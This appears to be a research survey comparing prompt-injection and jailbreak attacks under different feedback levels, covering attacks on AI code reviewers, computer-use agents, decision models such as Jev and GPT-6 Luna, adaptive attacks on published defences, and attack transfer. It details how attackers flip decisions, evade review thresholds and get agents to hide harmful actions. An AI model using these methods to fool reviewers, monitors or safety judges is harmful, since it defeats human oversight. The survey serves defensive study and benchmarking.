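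This experiment shows that graded written feedback can help an attacker more than a label alone, but not that text is as useful as scores, because no condition used the model's real probabilities. Some of the gain may also come from a difference in how the attacks search. The label-only attacks start with a heavily altered input that the model already gets wrong and then undo changes, much like the Boundary Attack on images, while the confidence-guided attack starts from the original and adds changes one at a time.

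### Verdicts, locations and explanations

Replies can also differ in how much they reveal. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tested this on AI systems that review proposed software changes. The attacker is an AI agent that submits code with a known vulnerability and revises it after each rejection. An attack succeeds only if the reviewer approves the code and an exploit still works on the approved version.

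They tested 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with up to five rounds of review for each. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 played both attacker and reviewer. The reviewer worked in the same way throughout, but the attacker saw different amounts of its feedback:

| What the attacker saw | Successes out of 159 |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 (11.9%) |
| Verdict and location of the fault | 25 (15.7%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 (20.8%) |

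The full explanation led to success in 14 cases where the verdict alone had failed, and the reverse never happened, a statistically significant difference. The separate effects of adding the location and then the explanation are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters more.

An explanation helps the attacker by identifying the fault the reviewer noticed. The attacker can fix that fault while leaving another route to the same vulnerability open, and the reviewer may accept the fix as evidence that the code is safe. The attacker could not tell what to fix from a score showing how close the code came to approval.

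The attacker that saw only verdicts also had a working exploit, so it could check for itself whether the vulnerability had survived each revision. It needed the reviewer only to learn whether the revision would pass review. Of the 33 successes with full explanations, 10 came on the first submission, before the attacker had received any feedback.

Runs with full explanations also used about 826 million tokens, compared with 113 million for verdicts alone, although both had the same limit of five rounds. Explanations may have led the attacker to do more useful work, but some of the gain could come from the extra computation. Each condition ran only once per vulnerability, so a few results could have changed by chance.

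The attacker's success depended more on what it could send than on the feedback it received. When Gong and colleagues also let it rewrite the description of the change and reply to the reviewer, successes rose from 33 to 70.

Withholding explanations makes it harder for honest contributors to fix rejected patches. Gong and colleagues cite a study of 100 correctly rejected patches in which coding agents fixed 8% when shown only the verdict and 21% when also shown an explanation. They recommend giving full feedback on ordinary faults, but withholding locations and explanations once a security-sensitive problem appears.

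### Feedback at a matched number of attempts

Comparing a guided attack with a single unoptimised attempt doesn't show how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from trying again. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in a study of computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The attacker plants a comment on a forum page that the agent reads while working for a user. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the planted action and also finishes the user's task.

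Both versions of the attack made up to ten attempts on each of 50 cases. One version used a fixed list of general tactics to write a new comment for each attempt. The other also had a second model analyze each failure and write a lesson for later attempts.

| Agent (release) | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
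| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

All three agents were easier to attack with lessons, although the size of each gain is uncertain. For Opus 4.8, the 95% intervals are 4% to 21% without lessons and 14% to 37% with them.

This attacker could see the agent's screens and actions, any reasoning the system returned, and whether the attack had worked. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than ordinary black-box access provides. Someone running their own copy of an agent could observe most of it, but an outsider posting on a forum would see almost none.

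The two versions are not exactly matched, because lessons carried over from one case to the next. The attacker might begin a new case having learned from dozens of failures on other cases, so the order of the cases may have affected the results. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues froze the lessons and gave the attacker one attempt at each of 50 new cases, with no further feedback. Success rates were again higher with the lessons than without them: 48% versus 28% on Opus 4.6, 20% versus 12% on Opus 4.8, and 26% versus 6% on Gemini. Extra attempts can't explain these gains, since each case got only one.

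Other experiments suggest that feedback matters more on harder targets. *VeriGrey* (2026) removed the attacker's information about which tools an agent had used. Average success on AgentDojo fell from 70.7% to 59.6%, and success on hard tasks fell from 43.3% to 21.6%. Without this information, the attack treated every variant as equally promising, so it could not focus on the better ones.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) compared a plain success signal with more detailed feedback from a trained model. Against GPT-4.1-nano, removing the detailed feedback lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, because plain successes were frequent enough to learn from. The detailed feedback was critical against GPT-5-nano, which was more robust. An untrained attacker that kept the best of several attempts, without the detailed feedback, succeeded 90.5% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano but only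 17.4% against GPT-5-nano. These results fit the earlier arithmetic for targets on which nearly every variant fails.

### Starting text and search method

An attacker's starting text can matter as much as the feedback. *IterInject* (2026) tested the two separately and together in prompt injections against Qwen3.5-27B. For one class of harmful action, it reports success rates of 24.2% with a prepared starting text alone, 18.3% with repeated refinement alone, and 66.7% with both. Refinement helped much more when the starting text was good, so two attacks that receive the same feedback can differ widely in success if one starts from a better text.

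In their main jailbreak experiments, Zhang and colleagues started from strong texts that earlier researchers had tailored to particular models. The text-only attacker therefore benefited from earlier testing as well as from the replies it received. To measure this advantage, Zhang and colleagues also started from random text. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack still succeeded on every request, with an average of 16.6 queries instead of 15.2. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, the success rate dropped from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9.

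In the image tests on GPT-4o mini, the gap in success rate between attacks using scores and attacks using text was 37 percentage points when they started from the original photographs, but only 3.5 when they started from the transferred ones. The transferred photographs already fooled the model 92.9% of the time with no further changes, so neither kind of feedback could add much.

*ECHO* comes closest to isolating the effect of the signal because it changed only the scoring rule, but it tested only one old model. Zhang and colleagues' prompt-injection test compares log-probabilities with text directly on more models, but on few cases. Their jailbreak test is harder to interpret because the search may have changed too. None of their comparisons lets one attacker use both log-probabilities and written judgements, although an attacker with access to scores would normally see the replies as well.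 On GPT-4.1 mini, such an attacker could ignore the log-probabilities and run the text-only attack that reached 98%. The 56% result is therefore evidence against one way of using scores, but it does not show how much scores would add for an attacker who already uses the text well.

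## Experiments on services that return probabilities

The log-probability of an agreeable opening can be a poor guide to whether a jailbreak will work. A decision model gives an attacker a more direct score, the probability of the answer the attacker wants, so scores should be especially useful in attacks on these models.

### How decision models work

In September 2026, the AI company TypeSafe released Jev, a decision model that the company's founder, Almeida, describes as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out" (*Introducing System One Models and Jev*, 2026). OpenAI's rival Decisions API, which uses the language model GPT-6 Luna, became generally available on 22 October (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026).

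A program that calls one of these services sends evidence, a question and an answer menu. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes that an app crashes on startup and that they need help today. The question is which team should handle the message, and the menu is billing, technical or delivery. Jev returns probabilities of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, so the program sends the message to the technical team. Jev can also give the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", or rate the evidence on a scale. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI's service supports the same three types of question.

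Operators use the probabilities to decide which cases a person reviews. The *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation lists "confidence-gated routing" as a standard pattern. For example, an operator might accept any answer with a probability of at least 0.85 and send the rest to staff. This saves work if the model makes most of its mistakes when it is unsure. Jev returns a separate confidence value for some questions, but Wang and colleagues point out that this value measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether the answer is correct.

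The people who write the evidence often want a particular answer. A customer may want a complaint to reach a certain team, and a programmer may want a security scanner to ignore a password left in some code. They can't change the question or the menu, but they can add text to the evidence. Depending on the product, they may also see the probabilities, and the score-guided searches described below apply only when they do.

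### When the probability rises but the decision stays the same

A decision model normally picks the option with the highest probability. An attacker's option can rise from 0.05 to 0.40 without changing the decision if another option still has 0.55. With three options, an option needs a probability above one third to be picked.

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) measured both the probabilities and the decisions. They adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. In each case, an agent has just used a tool, and the result contains a planted instruction. Jev chooses the agent's next action from three options, usually finishing the user's task, calling the same tool again, or calling the tool the attacker wants.

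The original instructions succeeded in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). Wu and Lim then ran a search that tried 24 more variants in each case and kept a variant when it raised the probability of the attacker's action. The best probability found, averaged over all cases, rose from 0.043 to 0.084. Most of the gain came within about eight queries, and the probability levelled off after about twelve. Successes doubled, but only to 18 cases (3.5%).

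An average of 0.084 is far below what an option needs to be chosen, so most decisions stayed the same. The attack succeeded in 18 of the 510 cases, and 14 of those successes came from the 17 cases that shared one attacker goal, which involved dispatching emergency services. It succeeded in 4 of the other 493 cases. Because the cases share goals and contexts, the 95% interval for the final success rate is wide, from 0% to 10%.

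Wu and Lim looked at which cases changed. In 13 cases, the attacker's action started within 0.1 of the correct one or already ahead of it, and all 13 ended as successes. In 29 others, the correct action had a larger lead but the planted text made up most of what the tool returned, and 4 of these succeeded. In the remaining 468, the correct action had a larger lead and the planted text was part of a longer result, and only one succeeded. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it can only suggest an explanation.

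### Why fresh validation calls matter

Jev can return slightly different probabilities for the same input, so a search that keeps the highest of 25 readings will tend to keep some that were high by luck.

The same problem affects decisions. Suppose an attacker tries 25 variants once each, and each has a 10% chance of making the model choose the attacker's action. A test that counts any success during the search would report a success rate of about 93%, because that is the chance that at least one variant succeeds. But if the tester sends the winning variant again, it still has only a 10% chance of succeeding. If the tester requires success on at least three of five new calls, the variant passes less than 1% of the time.

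Wu and Lim used the three-out-of-five rule. They took the best text for each case and sent it unchanged five more times, without using the results from the search. On these fresh calls, the average probability of the attacker's action was 0.035 higher than for the original text. The rise measured during the search was 0.041, so most of the improvement was real. They also validated the best texts found after 8 and 16 variants, and one case that passed at an earlier point failed at the end.

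### Longer searches and reusable texts

In each case, Wu and Lim's search tried at most 25 of 72 prepared combinations, including the first. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) ran searches of up to 2,000 queries, which took about two minutes each because Jev answers quickly. Their search changed individual words and kept the variants that raised the probability of the wrong answer.

The first tests used common prompt injections that stayed the same whatever Jev returned. None of them changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails. Each test compared an email containing the injection with a clean copy and a harmless control. The tests are not fully independent, because each request asked about the same email in four ways. Five of the injections also failed on every document tested from 11 other datasets.

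The score-guided search worked much better. Over nine datasets of news stories, patents, court decisions and other documents, it changed the answer for 58 of 180 targets (32%). Jev had originally decided all 180 correctly and confidently. The starting text had no effect on unseen documents from these datasets, so the successes depended on the changes made during the search. Half of the successful searches needed more than about 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

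Liu and colleagues checked each apparent success with three more calls and required at least two to give the wrong answer. Even so, only 50 of the 58 texts worked on at least 6 of 10 fresh queries. Counting only those 50 as successes, the success rate is 28%.

They also searched for one text per dataset that would work on many documents. They scored each variant by its average effect on ten documents, then added the best text to documents not used in the search. These texts changed 114 of 264 answers (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

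A reusable text did better overall than a separate search for each document, but the search for it had a larger budget. That search could try 5,000 variants on ten documents each, or up to 50,000 queries per dataset. Once the attacker has the text, using it on a new document takes no further queries. An attacker with score access to one copy of the service could therefore use the text where they get no feedback.

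The effect was weaker when Jev judged from records of AI agents' actions whether the agents had behaved safely. On one benchmark, a reusable text changed 9 of 30 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe". On another, it changed only 1 of 30, although it moved the average safety score 0.37 towards "safe". Wu and Lim also found that moving a score does not always change the decision.

A single decision model can answer many different questions, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a text found for one task would work on others. They tried the text from each of the nine datasets on the other eight, giving 72 combinations. On average, 18% of the answers changed. One text, which the search found using full scientific papers and a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, including one that asked whether news stories were about sport. Without that text,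 the average for the other 64 combinations is at most about 13%. An attacker can't count on a text working on other tasks, but one unusually effective text may be enough to attack several.

### Seven models and every wrong answer

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried to obtain each possible wrong answer separately, because an attacker may need a particular one. For example, an attacker who wants a complaint to reach one team may gain nothing if it goes to another wrong team. The experiment used 240 records, with 990 wrong answers to target in total, from 16 tasks such as routing complaints, classifying contract clauses and checking whether a suspected password in some code was real.

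The attacker could add text to one field of the evidence, and that text could openly assert the wrong answer. A person reading the record might notice this, so the threat applies mainly to decisions that nobody reviews. The search could use up to 256 queries for each target, and an attack counted as successful only if a fresh call returned the target answer.

For comparison, Birur and colleagues also tried nine fixed texts with one query each. The table gives the results in percentages, counting only records that the model answered correctly before the attack. The last two columns show the share of those records on which an attacker could get at least one wrong answer, calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

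| Model | Targets: average fixed text | Targets: search | Records: any fixed text | Records: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 45 | 60 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.5 | 36.6 | 47 | 64 |
| strands-2B | 8.8 | 57.3 | 57 | 88 |
| clef | 16.1 | 69.1 | 80 | 91 |
| decider-4b | 9.9 | 78.9 | 61 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Decisions API) | 20.9 | 88.2 | 93 | 98 |
| GLiNER2.5 | 33.1 | 99.4 | 99 | 100 |

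The search succeeded on three to eight times as many targets as the average fixed text, but its advantage is much smaller when measured by records. This is because an attacker could try all nine fixed texts on each record, and a record with several wrong answers gives the attacker several chances. On GPT-6 Luna, the nine fixed texts had already obtained a wrong answer on 93% of the records. The search still added a lot on some models, such as strands-2B, where it raised the share of records with a wrong answer from 57% to 88%.

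Successful searches were also short. The median number of queries ranged from 17 to 72 depending on the model.

An attack that fails to obtain the target answer can still lower the probability of the correct answer. Birur and colleagues examined a threshold of 0.85, below which a case would go to a person for review. Failed attacks pushed between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions they targeted below this threshold. An attacker could use this to flood the review queue without changing any decisions.

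The threshold was less reliable for detecting successful attacks. On both Jev models, strands-2B and clef, attacks changed at most 4.9% of confident decisions to wrong answers that also scored above 0.85. The figure was about 20% on GPT-6 Luna and decider-4b, and nearly 90% on GLiNER2.5.

### One model behind two interfaces

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna through the Decisions API and as an ordinary chat model. Birur and colleagues attacked it through both, using the same records, menus and targets. In the chat version, they asked the model to return only the letter of its chosen answer.

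| Interface | Feedback used by the search | Targets obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | Probability of every option, to two decimal places | 88.2% |
| Chat, no reasoning | Counts of each answer in nine replies | 76.5% |
| Chat, low reasoning | Counts of each answer in nine replies | 61.3% |
| Chat, high reasoning | Counts of each answer in nine replies | 59.9% |

The attacker had score access to the Decisions API but response-only access to the chat model. For the chat model, the search estimated a score by sending each variant nine times and counting the answers, which is much less precise than a returned probability. If the target answer has a true probability of 5%, there is a 63% chance that it appears in none of the nine replies, which makes the estimate zero. Chat attacks also cost about seven times as much per success as attacks on the Decisions API, even though the calculation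 left out the cost of the chat model's replies.

Birur and colleagues say that they can't attribute the drop from 88.2% to 76.5% to any one cause, so it may not reflect the value of exact probabilities alone. The two interfaces also differ in the hidden instructions they may give the model, in how the model produces its answer, and in whether it sees the names of the options that the attack text uses. OpenAI may also have trained the model differently for decisions. The only evidence that both services run the same model is that they report the same model name.

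The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret because all three chat attacks received the same kind of feedback. Success fell from 76.5% to 59.9% when the model reasoned at high effort before answering, a larger drop than the one between the two interfaces.

Attack texts found through the Decisions API worked on only 28.0% of targets in chat. An attacker therefore can't assume that texts found through one interface will work on another, even when both appear to use the same model.

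### Why the success rates range from 3.5% to 99.4%

The range is partly due to differences between the models. The 99.4% is for GLiNER2.5, a compact classifier that answered only 65% of the records correctly before any attack, while the 3.5% is for Jev. But results on Jev alone also vary widely. The table below compares the main results of four studies. The highest is from *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to write background sentences that fitted naturally into the evidence and left the correct answer unchanged.

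| Study | What the attacker could add | Answer sought | Maximum queries | Success rule | Success on Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | Variants from a prepared set | One harmful action | 25 | 3 of 5 fresh calls | 3.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | A short text that doesn't name the subject of the question | "No" instead of "yes" | 2,000 | 2 of 3 further calls | 32% |
| Birur and colleagues | Text that may assert the wrong answer | Each wrong answer in turn | 256 | 1 fresh call | 36.6% |
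| Xu and colleagues | Natural background that keeps the correct answer the same | The most likely wrong answer | 64 | Any call during the search | 61.4% |

A larger query budget helps within a study, but it does not explain the differences between studies. Liu and colleagues allowed about 30 times as many queries as Xu and colleagues but succeeded about half as often. They attacked only confident decisions and used only short texts made by changing individual words, while Xu and colleagues used a language model that could write new sentences for each case. Even when Jev gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9, Xu and colleagues succeeded 45.5% of the time.

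An attack's success rate can depend heavily on which wrong answers it targets and how successes are counted. Xu and colleagues targeted only the wrong answer with the highest probability before the attack, while Birur and colleagues had to try unlikely answers too. On Jev 1.13, Birur and colleagues obtained 36.6% of all their targets, but at least one wrong answer on 64% of records. The second figure is close to Xu and colleagues' 61.4% on the same version, though the match may be partly a coincidence because the tasks and permitted texts were different.

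Success also depends on the task. In one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, an agent had to choose which tool to use next, and their attacks succeeded on 85.7% of 70 decisions. Wu and Lim also attacked an agent's choice of next action, on the same version of Jev, and succeeded 3.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues could add a sentence to the user's own message, and an attack counted as a success if it led the agent to the most likely of the wrong tools. Wu and Lim could change only what a tool returned, and they had to get the agent to choose one particular harmful action, which usually started with a probability near zero.

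Whether an attack needs any search can depend on what the attacker is allowed to edit. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports success rates above 70% with two fixed texts on four decision models, including Jev 1.13 and 1.14. One text supplied false premises, so a model that calculated correctly from the page would still give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues' fixed injections never changed an answer, but they only asked for or asserted a different answer and did not alter the facts.

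Adding false facts may also change which answer is correct. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested several attacks on Jev and found that many of the changed predictions failed a check that the correct answer had stayed the same. Xu and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 250 successful texts. For 91.6% of the texts, a majority agreed that the text was natural, preserved the correct answer and added no decisive evidence against it.

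Xu and colleagues also count any success during the search without making a new call to confirm it, which could inflate the success rate. The result is at least repeatable under the same rule. When *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) reran the attack on one of the datasets, it found a 59.7% success rate, compared with the original 62.3%.

### Isolating the value of the score

Wu and Lim, Liu and colleagues, and Birur and colleagues all show that attacks guided by returned probabilities can succeed. None of them ran the same search without the probabilities, so their results don't show how many successes depended on them. In Wu and Lim's experiment, for example, successes rose from 9 to 18, but the attacker had gained 24 more attempts as well as feedback. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how much the probabilities contributed would require a search with the same budget but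 access only to the chosen answer.

Birur and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When the target answer's reported probability started near zero and another answer's was at least 0.99, the attacker could initially learn little from the score about progress towards the target. On Jev 1.13, attacks succeeded for 26% of these targets and 62% of the others. But the model was also most certain about these decisions, so they may have been harder to change. On GPT-6 Luna, the two success rates were almost the same.

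In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues took 140 decisions that Jev had made correctly and attacked each one twice, with up to 64 queries per attack. Both attacks used the same language model to write new sentences, without showing it any numbers. They differed only in how they selected earlier texts to build on. One favoured texts that had brought the target answer closer to winning, while the other used only whether the target answer had won.

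The search that used probabilities had a success rate 7.1 percentage points higher, or about ten more successes out of 140 decisions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The advantage grew with the number of queries, as we would expect if the search needs time to build on its better attempts.

The scores helped by making it possible to choose the better of two failed attempts and develop it further. Showing the scores to the language model that wrote the sentences brought no further improvement.

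Most of the successes didn't require feedback from earlier attempts. In a separate test on all 508 decisions that Jev had initially made correctly, Xu and colleagues wrote a new text for each attempt without building on earlier ones. This succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the full search. The two methods were almost level after 16 queries. The 13.4-point gap includes the benefits of both building on earlier texts and using scores to choose between them.

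Xu and colleagues chose each target by checking which wrong answer Jev gave the highest probability, and they used that target in every version of the search, so even the attackers without scores during the search had some help from probabilities. An attacker who saw only Jev's answers would have to guess which wrong answer was easiest to obtain, or already have one in mind. The 7.1 points therefore measure what the scores added after the target had been chosen.

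## Attacks with no feedback or only a yes-or-no signal

The searches against Jev sent it dozens to thousands of queries. An attacker with no-feedback access has no replies to learn from. They can try one attack and hope it works, copy from a list of known attacks, or develop an attack on another model and rely on it transferring.

The attacker may still benefit from feedback obtained elsewhere. An attack usually gets onto a list because it worked on some system, and a transferred attack may come after many rounds of trial and error on another model, like the reusable texts that Liu and colleagues found for Jev.

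Testers usually represent these attackers with static attacks. They send the same inputs to each system and count the successes.

### A one-prompt test

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, built its jailbreak test around an attacker who sends one prompt and never revises it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model received 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The test covers only text and excludes longer conversations and agents that use tools.

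The share of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreak rewrites. The rise averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to the rewrites than to the plain requests.

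Maple and colleagues do not yet know why. The models may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, the automated judge may have misread the replies, or the models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. In that last case, an attacker who could read the refusals might reword the request and succeed, but a one-prompt test would not show this.

The overall rate also averages techniques that differ widely in effectiveness. The most effective category produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while four others did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. An attacker who knew this would start with the most effective category, and one who could try several techniques on the same request would succeed even more often.

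The automated judge's errors make the absolute rates hard to interpret. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark replies, even if every reply were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so it must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark, and the published error rates can't be used to correct the results. Replies to jailbreaks are also harder to judge than replies to plain requests, so some of the 7.57-point difference may come from judging errors.

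Even this test used some feedback. For each technique, Maple and colleagues tried several versions on three development models and kept the ones that succeeded most often. One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight they tested, and they acknowledge that its result may be biased upward. For the other seven, the benchmark measures how well attacks tuned on a few older models transfer.

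### From one fixed text to an adaptive search

A defence that blocks most known attacks may fail once an attacker adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are defences that change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% with static attacks and above 95% with an adaptive search. The results for individual models are less uniform. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate of one fixed text from the AgentDojo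 benchmark, and the second is that of the search.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

The 1% result was measured on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Without either prompting defence, the fixed text succeeded against it only 5% of the time, so most of the apparent protection came from the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate stayed well below 95%.

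The jump from 1% to 99% doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two attacks differed in almost every other way too. The fixed attack used the same text in all 80 scenarios, while the search wrote new text for each scenario and could make up to 800 queries. The search counted a scenario as broken at the first success. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the variants with its maximum reasoning budget, after reading the target's replies to earlier attempts and a second model's score for each one.

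Nasr and colleagues did not run the same search without feedback. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed 13 queries or fewer, which left few failures to learn from. A capable model might have found many of those attacks by writing a dozen different versions without feedback. Feedback probably mattered more on GPT-5 Mini, where the median ranged from 38 to 110 queries depending on the defence.

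Tailoring the attack to the defence also helped. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON and 95% when the attacker had its paper and implementation. The attacker could query the target in both cases, so the 19-point difference reflects knowledge of the defence.

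The headline result of more than 90% also mixes levels of access. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most likely to break each defence and did not compare one attack across their three access settings (the model's weights, its output probabilities, or only its final output). Some attacks used scores calculated from the target's probabilities. Against filters that detect injected instructions, the search also received the filter's confidence score. The result shows that the defences were weak against determined attackers, but it can't show how much any one kind of feedback contributed.

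People did well without scores. In a competition with more than 500 participants, attackers could see the agent's reasoning and actions and whether each attempt had worked. The competition shared 29 scenarios with the automated search. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. The difference is partly due to the number of people trying. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

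Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text can't change which actions such an agent takes, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, but they show that adaptive attacks don't defeat every design.

### When the only signal is yes or no

Nasr and colleagues chose not to guide their search only by whether each attempt succeeded, because they expected this would make the search close to random guessing. They give no results for such a search. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on Jev, one did only a little worse than a search that used probabilities.

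In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a block-or-allow signal was enough to develop jailbreaks against safeguards that AI companies had deployed. The attempts raised many flags, so the paper recommends that providers monitor patterns across queries as well as individual queries.

### Attacks transferred between models

A prompt-injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan provided a large public test of how well attacks transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

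The participants could see how the agents responded. Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by running 2,679 of the successful attacks unchanged on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

Success rates depended strongly on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models at rates from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses.

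An attacker with no access to Opus 4.5 would therefore have learned very little by practising on Qwen3 VL. Practising on Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same company, would have been much more useful, because more than 10% of the attacks that worked on it also worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 also worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time.

The 2.5% average for Opus 4.5 includes the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it. At least half of those worked again, so attacks that had first succeeded against other models worked on Opus 4.5 at most about 1.7% of the time. Many attacks failed when repeated on the same model, so a failed transfer doesn't always mean that the new target is more resistant.

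The competition could make transfer look easier than it would be for an outsider, for two reasons. Participants could adapt a strategy that worked on one model to attack another, so some attacks had in effect already been tried on several models. Participants also saw the conversation that preceded the injected text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The transfer test kept these scenarios and changed only the model, whereas someone who publishes a web page usually has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the agent has.

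### What a low transfer rate establishes

Newer models have much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its later competitions because they transferred well. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
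| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. The Fable 5.1 figures are based on five successes in 7,124 runs. Fable 5.1's 15-attempt rate is about what 15 independent attempts at its single-attempt rate would give, as we would expect from a fixed list in which no attempt builds on the one before.

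These are good results against an attacker who has a stock of strong attacks but no access to the target. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would hold up against an attacker who can practise on the target. Anthropic notes that models included in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not included. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it means none of the reported models faced attacks that participants had developed on it.

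The Fable 5.1 test also included safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 23% of the runs. This probably had little effect on the result, since the success rate was 0.06% when Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

The results for GPT-5.1 show how much a stronger attacker can change the outcome. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an internal copy of the arena that Dziemian and colleagues had used. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The participants had also received feedback, so the gap must come from other advantages, such as GPT-Red's training or the number of attempts it made.

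Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. In its tests of browser agents, attacks that testers developed on Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded against newer Claude models when additional safeguards were off. As with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, attackers can benefit from practising on a related model.

### Static and adaptive tests compared

Static tests need few queries. In the AgentDojo experiments, testing one fixed text on all 80 scenarios took 80 queries, while the search could use up to 64,000 for each combination of model and defence. A developer can therefore run a static test on every new version of a model to see whether anything has got worse.

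Fixed lists of attacks are also easier to repeat, because they give every model the same inputs. Nasr and colleagues found that their search varied a lot from one run to the next, and they warn against comparing their success rates across defences because the benchmarks and attacks differed. An adaptive result also depends on the attacker's ability, as GPT-Red showed and as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found when it compared attacking models.

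But using the same inputs doesn't always make a comparison fair. If the inputs are public, developers can train their models on them, which is one reason MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. Known attacks also go out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held its competition six times by August 2026. New attacks keep a test relevant but make its results harder to compare over time. In an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, unsafe replies rose by 19.8 percentage points. Maple and colleagues caution that the fall from that figure to 7.57 does not show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

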